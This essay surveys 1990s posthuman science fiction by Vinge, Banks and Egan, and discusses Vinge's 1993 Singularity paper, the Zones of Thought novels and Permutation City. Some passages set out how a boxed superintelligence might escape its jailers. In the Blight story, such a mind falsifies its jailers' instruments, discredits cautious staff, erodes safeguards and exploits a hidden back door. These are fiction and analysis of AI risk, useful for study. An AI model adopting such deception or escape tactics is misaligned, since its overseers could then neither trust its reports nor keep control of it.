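# Posthuman science fiction of the 1990s: Vinge, Egan, Banks and their machine successors

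## The idea of a machine successor and the writers who took it up

During the 1990s several science fiction novelists wrote at length about civilizations in which machines, or human minds running on machines, have taken humanity's place. The best known were Vernor Vinge, an American who taught mathematics and computer science; Greg Egan, an Australian programmer; and Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist and socialist. Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), the source of the word "robot", a workforce of robots destroys humanity. The novelists of the 1990s described in more practical detail what the new minds run on, how they reproduce, what they want, and what they do about people who are still made of flesh. Some of their readers went on to study the risks of AI or to run companies that build it.

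### Four terms

A *machine successor* is a mind or civilization that runs on machines and takes humanity's place. A community of software minds that governed the Earth after the last human had died would be one example. Such minds might be copied from people, built by people, or evolved inside a computer.

An *upload* is a person's mind running as software. If doctors scan a woman's brain as she dies and she later talks to her children from a computer, she is an upload. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the procedure into three steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Technicians first scan a brain in great detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and putting the slices through automated microscopes. They then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they run the result on a powerful computer, where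 the mind can control a robot body or live in a simulated world. Nobody has done this to a human being, but science fiction readers of the 1990s knew the idea well. The SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* entry lists a forerunner from 1943 and describes uploading as a virtual cliché in the years after Vinge used it in *True Names* (1981).

A *superintelligence* is a mind much more capable than any human in nearly every field. A machine that could outdo the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at a peace conference would qualify, but a program that excels only at chess would not.

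A *posthuman* is a being that descends from humans, biologically or by design, but is too different from them to be called human. An example is a person who has lived ten thousand years and rebuilt her own memory to hold them. In an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to overcome human limits, Bostrom (2003) warns against taking the word to mean that no humans remain. "Posthuman" describes what a being is like, while "machine successor" describes the position it holds, so an upload who works as a clerk in a city that humans run is not a machine successor.

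### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge set out the reasoning behind such stories in a talk at a symposium held by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) lists him among the keynote speakers, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates of computing power he relied on. The symposium was meant to encourage thinking about the science that the next thousand years of space exploration would need, but Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

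Vinge called this event the *Singularity*, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and humans can no longer predict the future. The earliest use cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Vinge's January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which compares the change to the impenetrable center of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only very fast. In Vinge's version, the change happens because something smarter than people starts doing the inventing.

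Vinge based the thirty-year claim mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

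The number of routes, which Vinge took as a further reason for confidence, is a weaker reason than it looks, because by his own account the computer, the network and the interface all depend on the same improvement in hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the paper with notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) adds that the biological route also depends indirectly on this improvement. If it levelled off, progress on all four routes would suffer.

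"The Coming Technological Singularity" considers the possibility that machines will never develop minds. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people usually assume. In that case, the machines of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and progress would stall before any machine developed a mind. In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the strongest objection was instead that programmers might get the hardware but never learn to organize it into a mind. He still found the original range of dates reasonable.

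Vinge argued that the first superhuman mind would set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, since every trial has to play out in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would pull away from humans as humans pulled away from other animals, and it could also design its own successor. The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

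The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people confine a superhuman machine physically, or build rules into it, and examine its results before using them. Vinge answered the physical proposal with a thought experiment in which a person is shut in a house, with little access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. Three years for the prisoner would last about a minute and a half for the masters.

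The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment is faster than the jailers but no cleverer. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and thought that a strongly superhuman one would differ in kind, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight. The argument therefore doesn't require a machine cleverer than people, but it does assume that the machine wants to get out. Vinge's prisoner is a human being, who dislikes captivity. Whether a machine would dislike it too depends on what the machine cares about, and Vinge did not argue that point.

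Vinge had a different argument against built-in rules modeled on the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people. He allowed that strict rules might make a machine safe, but they would also make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would push people toward the more dangerous kind. This argument would not hold if builders could keep an agreement, but Vinge thought they could not. Even if every government were terrified of the outcome, he argued, the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

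### Would humans survive?

The paper is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, but Vinge did not promise that humans would survive. He called physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. He drew on how people treat animals and imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger ones. Some might only process signals. Others, perhaps the closest thing to humans left, might be very humanlike but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

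At the other extreme, Vinge imagined people getting whatever they wished for. Humans would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated well, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". He found this outcome troubling too. A mind must grow to live forever, because otherwise it would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, but as it grows it may lose much of its fellow-feeling for the person it once was. Minds that can copy and merge pieces of themselves would also hardly be individuals in the present sense. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil".

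Vinge favored more work on amplifying human intelligence and had hoped that starting from people would be safer than building a mind from nothing. By the end of the paper he had mostly given up that hope, in a passage that bears directly on the novels. Millions of years of deadly competition have shaped humans, he argued, and a creature built from nothing might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

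Vinge's later remarks lean toward human survival but don't settle the question. The 2003 notes distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or more and leaves time to plan. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge (2007) told a San Francisco audience that AIs would probably be wise enough to keep humans around as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. The host asked how long the machines would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to spare it. "About four hours," Vinge said. The answer sounds like a joke, but he was serious in suggesting that AIs would spare people because they were useful, rather than out of affection.

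Three fates for humanity recur in ideas about machine successors and in the novels. In *replacement*, machines take over and humans die out or lose any place in the world. In *absorption*, humans become the successors themselves, by uploading or merging with machines. In *guardianship*, humans remain human while far more powerful machines look after them. One world can contain more than one of these fates. Vinge's best case, for example, is absorption for those who want it and guardianship for the rest.

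The line between absorption and replacement can be hard to draw, because it depends on whether an upload is really the person whose brain was scanned. Bostrom reports a widely accepted view that you survive as long as your memories, values and dispositions carry over and your earlier self helps to cause your later one. Someone who rejects that view will think that the people who were uploaded have died and been replaced by imitations. Guardianship is precarious, as Vinge's word "appearance" suggests, because people who only seem to be in charge depend on their guardians continuing to want them to live well.

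### The writers and their books

Vinge believed that science fiction writers were the first to feel the Singularity, as a problem in their own work. When they extrapolated technology honestly, they soon arrived at minds that no human author could portray, and met what Vinge called in his 1993 paper "an opaque wall across the future". In his 1983 *Omni* column, he had already suggested a grim way round it. A writer could set a story more than a century ahead by putting a nuclear war in between, so that the world stayed intelligible. By 2003 he spoke of many tricks for keeping superhuman machines out of a plot or at a safe distance.

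The three main authors dealt differently with the difficulty of imagining a future shaped by minds greater than human. Vinge invented a galaxy in which the laws of nature permit superintelligence only in the outer regions. Egan made software people his main characters and followed their thinking from the inside. The SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* entry describes the role of science in human society and psychology as a core concern of almost all his fiction. Banks put benevolent machines in charge of a society without money and wrote mostly about the people who live in it or work for it.

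| Year | Novel | Author | Machines or uploads in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 onward | The Culture novels, including *Excession* (1996) | Iain M. Banks | Minds that run ships and habitats |
| 1992 | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Vernor Vinge | Powers, the superintelligences of the outer galaxy |
| 1994 | *Permutation City* | Greg Egan | Uploads, and life that evolves in a computer |
| 1994 (online 2002) | *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams | A computer that grants people's wishes |
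| 1997 | *Diaspora* | Greg Egan | Citizens of software communities |
| 1998 | *The Cassini Division* | Ken MacLeod | Uploads who have settled on Jupiter |
| 1999 | *A Deepness in the Sky* | Vernor Vinge | No superintelligence, because nature forbids it there |

The idea spread quickly enough to attract mockery. In spring 1994 a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described talk of the Singularity as a symptom of an illness whose sufferers declare genetic engineering obsolete. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes MacLeod's 1996 novel *The Stone Canal*, in which a speaker vows that people will control the Singularity as they learned to control fire.

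### Three questions to ask of each book

Human values, here, are the things humans care about for their own sake, such as other people, curiosity, play and fairness. A machine successor has them if it cares about these things too, which depends partly on how it came to exist. An upload begins with the values of a particular person, good or bad. A machine that learns from experience as a child does might pick up values from those around it. A mind that programmers evolve by trial and selection might, as Bostrom notes, not closely resemble a human brain, and then there is little reason to expect it to share human concerns by default. Any mind capable of *self-modification*, the deliberate editing of its own desires, memories or abilities, may not keep the values it started with.

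Machine successors may replace biological humans, absorb them, act as their guardians or do some mixture of these, and it matters whether the humans had a choice. A person who uploads gladly and a person whom a machine scans by force both end up as software, but only the first agreed to it.

*Does the author present the outcome as a loss or as a gain?* A novelist can describe the end of biological humans calmly and a machine paradise with disgust, so the plot alone doesn't settle this. This question is also the easiest to get wrong, because a character's opinion need not be the author's. Vinge declined to give a verdict in 1993, but he offered the consolation that much of what people value "(knowledge, memory, thought) need never be lost", a list that leaves out other people, play and fairness.

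## Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep (1992) and A Deepness in the Sky (1999)

*A Fire Upon the Deep* and its prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, both won the Hugo Award. They take place in a galaxy where the natural limit on a mind's intelligence depends on its location. Near the galactic center, almost nothing can think. At the outer edge, superintelligences emerge and usually fall silent within about ten years. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Blight, a superintelligence from an ancient archive, turns people into tools. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, human rulers do the same with a virus.

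### The zones of thought

Vinge divides the galaxy into four regions, the *zones of thought*. They roughly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass, so intelligence is most limited in the dense center.

| Zone | Where it lies | Minds and computers | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core and its surroundings | Only minimal intelligence, biological or artificial | A ship that strays in is unlikely ever to leave |
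| Slow Zone | Around the Depths; includes Earth | Human intelligence and ordinary computers, but no conscious machines | Slower than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy, including space well above and below the disk | Machines as intelligent as people, and better ones toward the top | From about one light-year a day at the bottom to dozens an hour in the middle |
| Transcend | Mostly more than 40,000 light-years from the center | Superintelligence | Faster than light |

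Speed and intelligence go together in the Beyond because a starship travels there in a long series of tiny jumps, each of which it has to calculate. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a reader's guide that quotes the novel at length, gives figures for the main characters' ship. In the middle of the Beyond, the ship makes ten jumps a second, each a thousandth of a light-year long, which comes to more than thirty light-years an hour. As it sinks toward the Slow Zone, the calculations take longer and the ship slows down.

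Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone who appears in both novels, joins a fleet of twenty ships bound for the galactic core. The captain reasons that the oldest and most advanced races must live there, where the stars are close together. After a thousand years and 250 light-years, the fleet crosses the edge of the Depths without knowing that the edge exists. The ships drop out one after another through computer failure or incompetence. Pham later guesses that he and the other survivors were functioning at an IQ of about 60 when they tampered with their life support and probably killed themselves.

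Vinge never explains the physics, and his characters don't know whether the zones are natural. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the website Tor.com, attributes the zones to superhuman minds that divided up the galaxy. The end of the novel hints at makers greater than any superintelligence the characters have met, but nobody finds out who they were.

The zones keep humans alive, whoever made them. Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian in the Beyond and the novel's main human character, compares the lower zones to the deep ocean. Beings at the surface sometimes fish there or let poison drift down, but they can't easily reach the creatures below. Without the zones, she says, minds of human level would probably not exist at all. This is a bleak view of how people would fare beside superintelligences, because in Ravna's account distance protects people much more than the goodwill of the minds above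 does.

### How to write about a mind smarter than the author

The zones solve the problem Vinge described in his 1993 paper, that honest extrapolation soon leads a novelist to minds he cannot portray. He had tried another solution in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters sit out the Singularity in a stasis field and emerge into a world everyone else has left. In *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again*, Brown (2017) traces the zones to the 1988 story "The Blabber", in which traders from the Beyond visit a human colony just inside the Slow Zone.

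The zones give the Singularity a location instead of a date. Characters can live at some distance from it, trade with it or flee from it, and Vinge only has to describe what they could perceive from where they are. He did not think the real universe worked this way. The novel places Earth in the Slow Zone, where nobody can build a thinking machine, but Vinge expected one on the real Earth by 2030.

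Vinge mostly shows the superintelligences through witnesses. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, an essay for an annotated edition, he recalls that the half of the story about Ravna was "enormously difficult" to write. He had to throw away an early draft in which she was a secret agent working with an alien. He replaced the alien with Pham, whom a superintelligence rebuilds from a frozen corpse and uses as its agent. This gave Vinge "a direct witness" to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the superintelligences.

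The prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* has no witness through whom Vinge (1992) could describe events. It opens with the author, or the narrator, admitting that describing what follows may be impossible: "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." A few pages later Vinge enters the Blight's own thoughts, though he wrote in his working notes, included in the annotated edition, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" He uses human emotions as approximations, giving the Blight something a human might call elation, horror or suspicion. At the end of the novel, when Pham briefly shares the thoughts of a superintelligence, Vinge resorts to a simile that compares planets and stars to grains of sand on a beach.

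Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the first people to work full time on the risks of AI, criticized Vinge's portrayal of superintelligence in a mailing list post, *Re: Zones of Thought*. Yudkowsky (1996) compared Vinge writing about a superintelligence to an amoeba writing about a human. He argued that a real superintelligence would not fade out after ten years or let the Blight surprise it. It would work out how to defeat the Blight without trying, and it would understand physics well enough to rewrite the zones.

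Vinge has an answer to some of these objections. The superintelligence that the Blight surprises is losing to another superintelligence, as one chess grandmaster can lose to another. Humans manage to fool the Blight because something on its own level has already planted blind spots in it. The objection about rewriting the zones is harder to answer. Vinge could only reply that the zones' makers are as far above ordinary superintelligences as those are above people, which moves the problem up a level.

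Yudkowsky was also guessing at how a smarter mind would behave, but he mostly predicted results. It's easier to predict that a chess champion will beat you than to predict the champion's moves. AI safety researchers later named this kind of reasoning after Vinge.

A story is hard to tell if its human characters can't affect the outcome. To leave room for them, an author writing about machine successors can keep the superintelligence offstage, cripple it, kill it early, or give it a personality that a clever human could have invented. Fiction therefore leans toward futures in which humans survive and matter, regardless of how likely those futures are.

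No novelist can write out the plans of a mind far beyond human ability, but its goal may be simple enough to state, and the people building it make ordinary human mistakes. *A Fire Upon the Deep* is most convincing about such goals and mistakes, and it presents many of them in its first few pages.

### The waking of the Blight

In the earliest draft, a warlike empire unleashed the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid defeat. In the published novel, the culprits are a small expedition from a prosperous human colony called Straumli Realm. They are "archaeologist programmers" who bring their families, set up a school and hope to get rich. Vinge worried about this change, writing in his notes that he did not want to disparage the pursuit of wealth, and he later toned the passage down. The change makes the disaster easier to imagine, because it no longer takes wicked or desperate people to cause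 it.

The expedition has found an archive that dropped off the galaxy's networks about five billion years earlier. It lies under a dead planet just inside the Transcend. The team regards it as a library that can't do anything by itself, and plans to read it with trusted computers brought from home. To read further, they have to follow instructions in the archive, which Vinge calls recipes. They build data structures, then a local network faster than anything at home, and then new nodes from further recipes. After about a year, the network has surpassed human intelligence, "almost without the humans realizing". By now the trusted computers are only a front end for machines built from the recipes.

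When Pham hears about this, he asks how careful people could have failed so badly. They had put the laboratory far from home, and they could have stopped whenever the results departed from the records. Ravna and an alien trader named Blueshell explain why caution was not enough. The recipes only run properly in the Transcend, so there is no safe place to test them, and a running recipe may itself become a mind. A well-designed trap works as expected through all the early stages. Once one of the new devices gets onto the laboratory's network, it can falsify what the staff see, so that the most cautious people look incompetent and false emergencies push everyone else into building more powerful machines with fewer safeguards.

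The Blight controls its jailers' instruments, unlike the prisoner in Vinge's 1993 thought experiment. It lies to them through every camera and in every message from home. Early on, they had stopped supply flights as a precaution, at the archive's suggestion, so they have only two ships, a frigate and a freighter, when they try to escape.

The Blight has opponents inside the network. When the team started what Vinge calls "ego-level programs", it created copies of two researchers, Sjana and Arne. These copies are uploads, though Vinge doesn't use the word. For a few days they hide at the edges of the growing mind, pitying the humans because they will die and themselves because they will not. They realize that the Blight should have found them by now, and conclude that something else in the archive, perhaps an antidote, is shielding them.

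The frigate and the freighter take off as the Blight is about to spread to the stars. The Blight is untroubled until it finds an inventory record of a data container loaded onto the frigate. Its only weapon is a communications laser, which it plays over the hull until the light reaches a sensor whose warnings the ship's computer cannot ignore. It uses the sensor to enter the computer, which it had prepared in advance, and tries to cancel the frigate's jump. It is a few milliseconds too late to do so cleanly, and the frigate blows up. The Blight believes it has destroyed the only thing that could hurt it. It scarcely notices the freighter, which escapes with sleeping children and the real antidote, the Countermeasure.

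### What the Blight does to others, and what it costs to stop it

Straumli Realm falls within weeks. Blueshell, who was there, remembers officials behaving as if they had become somebody's fingers. In an introduction to the novel, Clute (2020) describes whole populations "husked into obscene puppets". Outsiders can't tell how much is left of the victims. Someone speculates on the galaxy's network that the Blight's territory may no longer hold any self-aware minds, only billions of remotely operated devices. If so, the Blight would be the only inhabitant of whatever succeeded those civilizations.

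Blueshell's species, the Skroderiders, is in danger of the same fate. They are plantlike creatures that evolved sitting still in the surf, with almost no short-term memory. In the remote past, a benefactor gave them six-wheeled carts that let them move around and remember conversations. Partway through the voyage to rescue the children, Ravna and Pham discover that the Blight can take control of any Rider through its cart. Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk are traveling with them, and Pham stops trusting the two Riders, though they have done nothing wrong and knew nothing about the danger. Blueshell later dies saving one of the children.

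The discovery is more disturbing than the conquest of Straum because the Riders depend completely on their carts. They have spread across the Beyond and traded peacefully for longer than humans have existed. All that time, the carts contained a back door that no Rider could have found by examining their own thoughts, and whose owner might never have returned.

Meanwhile, a rumor spreads on the network that the Blight works through humans. A fleet of alien fanatics responds by destroying Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilization in the Beyond. One correspondent, whose messages have been translated so many times that they read as nonsense, wonders whether humans have six legs and thinks this would explain everything. Nobody takes the idea seriously, but it is close to the truth about the Riders, who have six wheels.

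The Blight also kills other superintelligences. One of them, Old One, has been buying information about the Blight at Relay, the communications center where Ravna works, and has rebuilt Pham as its agent there. The Blight attacks Relay and murders Old One, which spends its last moments forcing as much of its knowledge as will fit into Pham's brain, nearly killing him. Afterward he sometimes loses self-awareness for hours while his mind runs the programs Old One left.

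With that knowledge, Pham can operate the Countermeasure when the rescuers reach the planet where the freighter landed. The device draws power from the local sun and first pulls the boundary of the Slow Zone inward, briefly putting the planet in something like the Transcend. This also speeds up the Blight's fleet to twenty light-years an hour, which cuts the time the heroes have left from almost two days to barely two hours, and the fleet keeps accelerating. Then the boundary rushes outward, thousands of light-years past its old position. A large part of the Beyond permanently becomes Slow Zone, and the Blight dies because a mind like it cannot run there.

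Trillions of others also die, because thousands of civilizations depend on machines and ships that have just stopped working. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* quotes the passage in which Ravna, before the wave arrives, thinks of the trillions above them "who lived in peace". Nobody asks for their consent or has time to warn them. Vinge offers no calculation to show that the deaths were worth it. A comparison with a permanent Blight might justify them, but everyone who makes that comparison is about to be killed by the Blight.

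### Do these minds have human values?

Vinge's *Powers* are superintelligences living in the Transcend, and Old One is an example. Some are former civilizations that moved outward and became superintelligent, and others are minds that such civilizations built. They vary in how malevolent, playful or indifferent they are, but nearly all are more interested in other things than in harming the peoples below. Powers rarely stay in touch for more than ten years, and Old One got its name for lasting eleven. According to a 2001 review of both novels in Strange Horizons, the Powers' concerns become mostly incomprehensible to lesser minds, and the dangerous exceptions that turn back with malign intent are known as Perversions.

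Ravna explains the Powers' short attention span with the argument about runaway intelligence from Vinge's 1993 paper: a Power changes so fast that its creators may not survive the process. In the paper this speed ends the human era, but in the novel it takes the Powers away from human affairs before they do much damage. The second outcome is convenient for the plot, but Vinge gives no strong reason to expect it, since a Power that has lost interest in people might still want the matter they are made of.

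The Blight is the most dangerous mind in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but probably not the most intelligent. A military intelligence firm in the Beyond points out that other Perversions have been almost as powerful, and that this one stands out for its stability. It shows no sign of inner development and is in some ways less than a Power, so it may never lose interest in ruling others.

It's hard to find any human values in the Blight. It wants to survive and to control, and once it is safe, its mood settles into what might best be called "simple hunger". Vinge cut a line from the prologue in which he asked what emotion a fungus needs, since it simply spreads. Nobody in the story knows who wrote the original recipe for the Blight or why. The researchers who ran the recipe did all the work of bringing the Blight to life but contributed nothing to its goals. Those goals came from the archive along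 with the instructions, and the researchers had no way to read them.

Old One is a less clear-cut case. It has a sense of humor and curiosity, which most lists of human values include. What is left of it in Pham finds it "almost worth dying for" to glimpse something greater than the Powers. Just before Pham dies, it tells him that his memories are real and that he was not merely its invention, which looks like kindness. But it also bought him as a specimen, spoke through him when it liked, and used his head to preserve part of itself. Pham insists that this differs from what the Blight does to Riders because he is still in charge of his own soul, though he concedes that he is badly placed to judge.

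The copies of Sjana and Arne are the machine minds that most plainly share human values. They have existed for only a few weeks, they know they are losing their humanity, and they spend the time they have left trying to save people. This fits the idea that an upload starts out with the values of the person it came from. Vinge doesn't let them live long enough to show whether those values would last.

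Vinge presents joining the Powers as both tempting and frightening. Pham at first calls the Transcend "Heaven" and is ready to sell himself to get there. By the end of an evening with Ravna and the Riders, he talks about little fish that risk everything for a piece of godhood and can't tell heaven from hell when they find it. Clute thinks Banks, who also wrote about civilizations leaving the ordinary universe, took a darker view of such departures than Vinge did.

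### A Deepness in the Sky: people in place of machines

The prequel takes place tens of thousands of years earlier and entirely inside the Slow Zone. Its characters have never heard of the zones and know only that humanity has tried and failed for thousands of years to build a thinking machine. Readers of the first novel know why, and also know why Pham is making a mistake when he decides at the end to look for advanced civilizations near the galactic core.

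Without AI or faster-than-light travel, planetary civilizations rise, become too complex to manage, collapse and start again. Pham's people, the Qeng Ho, are traders who travel between them at a fraction of the speed of light. They rarely write new software, because somebody has almost certainly written it already. Their *programmer-archaeologists* search through millennia of old code for something that nearly fits and patch it until it does. A counter deep in the fleet's timekeeping program started at the beginning of 1970, the point from which the Unix operating system counts time. Most people think it started some fifteen million seconds earlier, when humans first stepped onto the Moon.

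The Qeng Ho arrive at a planet of intelligent spiders shortly before a rival fleet from a human society called the Emergents. Early in the novel, the young trader Ezr Vinh attends an Emergent banquet with Trixia Bonsol, a linguist he loves. Trixia wants a closer look at the paintings on the walls because she believes native art reveals the heart of a culture. The banquet is a trap to infect the guests with a virus called mindrot, and the Emergents attack as the symptoms appear.

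Mindrot, a virus, once killed great numbers of people on the Emergents' home world. The Emergents learned to control it and developed a treatment called *Focus*. The virus settles in the victim's brain, and technicians use a device like an MRI scanner to make it release toxins at chosen places. Skilled technicians can leave a person's expertise intact and remove nearly every other interest, so that a Focused translator wants only to translate. They can't always reverse the treatment. At home, the Emergents educate people to a high level before Focusing them. Trixia becomes one of the Focused translators who study the Spiders' language, and Ezr spends years trying to get her back.

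The Focused resemble the single-minded human components that Vinge imagined in his 1993 paper, except that in *A Deepness in the Sky* there is no superhuman mind for them to serve. The rulers want thinking machines but cannot build them, so they use people instead. Unlike uploading, which keeps the person and replaces the body, Focus keeps the body and most of the skill but discards much of the person. It also resembles self-modification, except that somebody else makes the changes. A Focused mind began with ordinary human values and has lost most of them, so a mind's human origin guarantees very little about its values if someone can edit it.

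The novel's strongest argument for Focus comes from its hero. Pham is living in the captured fleet under a false name and plotting against the Emergents. For most of his life he has wanted to build an empire that would end the cycle of collapse, but he has lacked a way to run anything so complicated, and Focus would give him one. He plans to overthrow the Emergents and keep their technology, until Ezr finds out and confronts him. Pham changes his mind because he learns in detail what Focus does to its victims. By the end he has promised to free every Focused person in the Emergents' worlds, giving up the best chance of a stable civilization that anyone in the book has found.

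In an obituary of Vinge, *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, the economics writer Noah Smith reads the Blight as elemental authoritarianism and *A Deepness in the Sky* as a story about slow progress and the institutions that drive invention. His reading fits the second book better, because the Emergents have recognizable political motives and their prisoners can trade with them, corrupt them and eventually defeat them, while nobody can do any of that with the Blight. Still, both antagonists gain power by taking over other minds, and it seems to matter little in Vinge's moral scheme whether a machine does it.

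### Rereading the books after language models

Some readers who returned to the novels in the 2020s saw parallels to language models. One, rereading them in 2026, described Focus as a technology for turning humans into language models. The Focused analyze data, translate and program all day without getting bored. They also have faults that users of language models recognize, such as stating things that aren't true, following the letter of an instruction while missing its purpose, and leaning toward whatever their training emphasized. Another reader, writing in 2024, compared the work of the programmer-archaeologists to prompting a language model, because in both cases the answer is probably in there somewhere and the skill lies in getting it out.

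The likeness is strongest in the problem of control. The Emergents own minds that do superb work but care only about their subject, so they have to keep steering those minds toward the rulers' goals. They don't fully succeed, as some of the Spiders learn about the humans overhead and spend years secretly winning over the Focused. The translators' work is also misleading in a familiar way. Much of the book shows the Spiders driving cars and listening to the radio like people in an old-fashioned novel, but the translators have been supplying the human touches. Their translation reads beautifully but leaves out how alien the Spiders are.

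The comparison fails in other respects. Focus narrows a mind, whereas one language model can handle law, chemistry and verse. Each Focused expert takes decades to raise and can't be duplicated, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A programmer-archaeologist finds a program that somebody wrote for a purpose and can read it line by line, but a model produces new text by a process that its makers only partly understand. The premise behind Focus is the most dated part. The Emergents need human brains because software is supposedly too rigid for creative work, but software now does a good deal of that work.

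The third novel in the series, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), has a parallel that doesn't depend on how the machines work. The rescued children grew up with near-superhuman software in the High Beyond, and the Countermeasure has stranded them in the Slow Zone with a ship's computer that the 2026 rereader puts at about the level of 2022. They expect to describe what they want and have the machine do it, and they think writing an algorithm by hand is for small children. When one of them needs a cure, they are shocked to learn that somebody has to run experiments to find one, and their frustration grows into a political revolt.

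The Blight is a poor match for a language model. When a commenter objected that Vinge's AIs were more like agents, with aims of their own, the rereader replied that people now build agents out of language models, and that the resemblance is mostly to the machines of the Slow Zone. The closer parallel is with the researchers, who let the thing they were testing tell them how to test it and then relied on its reports. The rereader also wrote that people in the novel were lucky because superintelligences who cared about them helped, and that real people could not count on this. Vinge's characters could hardly count on it either, since Old One acted when the Blight was already killing it, and the Countermeasure worked without conscious thought and killed trillions of bystanders.

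The comparison also leaves out what makes Focus an atrocity. Ezr remembers Trixia at the banquet, curious about the paintings, so the reader can see what she has lost. A language model has no earlier self of that kind. The novel doesn't help much with the separate question of whether anyone could wrong such a program, because no one in it, including the rulers, has to wonder whether the Focused were ever people.

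## Greg Egan's Permutation City (1994)

The copied researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* live for only a few weeks. *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) gives copied people unlimited time and the power to rewrite their own desires. One of them, Peer, ends up with passions that his software picks at random. The novel's other successors, the Lambertians, are insect-like beings that evolve inside a computer and are not based on human minds. The uploads tell the Lambertians who made them, but the Lambertians don't believe it, and the uploads' world collapses.

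The story begins in Sydney in the mid-twenty-first century. Paul Durham, an insurance salesman who has spent ten years in a psychiatric hospital, offers immortality to the richest uploads in the world. He hires Maria Deluca to design a planet for them. She is a programmer who is short of work and wants to pay for a scan of her dying mother.

### Copies

Egan calls an upload a *Copy*. In the novel's history, Copies develop from the computer models that surgeons use to rehearse operations and researchers use to test drugs. By 2020 scanners can map individual neurons in a living brain and measure the connections between them. In 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon, John Vines, wakes a Copy of himself. It compares the experience to being buried alive and asks to get out. Vines shuts it down and later repeats the run several times, reasoning that an identical simulation can't cause additional distress.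 Headlines about the experiment focus entirely on the prospect of immortality.

A Copy's brain is modeled down to individual neurons, while separate programs imitate what organs such as the liver or thyroid gland do without simulating the chemistry. No part of a Copy is modeled at the level of atoms or molecules. Its surroundings are cruder, because the software Egan describes works out in detail only what the Copy is looking at. A Bosch poster behind the Copy's back is reduced to a single gray rectangle.

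Even with these shortcuts, the fastest Copies think seventeen times more slowly than flesh-and-blood people, so a Copy's day takes about two and a half weeks outside. Spending more money doesn't make them any faster, because a Copy spread over more machines loses more time passing data between them than it gains from the extra processors. Visitors can slow their own brains to match, but an afternoon with a great-grandfather then takes half a week.

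Only rich Copies run that fast. Thomas Riemann, a dead German tycoon, has six human assistants who work in shifts and a foundation that owns his hardware. Poorer Copies live on small trust funds and rent computing time on a world market, moving from city to city to find the lowest price. At best they run about thirty times slower than real time, and often more than sixty times slower. At that speed they can't hold a job or keep up with friends outside, so they meet in "Slow Clubs", where everyone runs at the pace of the slowest person present. In November 2050 a weather-control project called Operation Butterfly buys all the computing power on the market to simulate a typhoon, and some of the poorer Copies stop running for more than ten hours.

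Copies are legally software. They control fortunes through trusts and foundations, but no court will accept their testimony, which hampers the police when they investigate Durham for fraud. In 2051 the US Supreme Court upholds a Californian law that lets the authorities seize and examine a Copy of a suspected criminal, although the Copy can't stand trial. Thomas expects Europe to grant Copies full human rights within about ten years. Durham warns him that they will lose those rights, because the public won't let rich immortals occupy computers that could be preventing floods and droughts.

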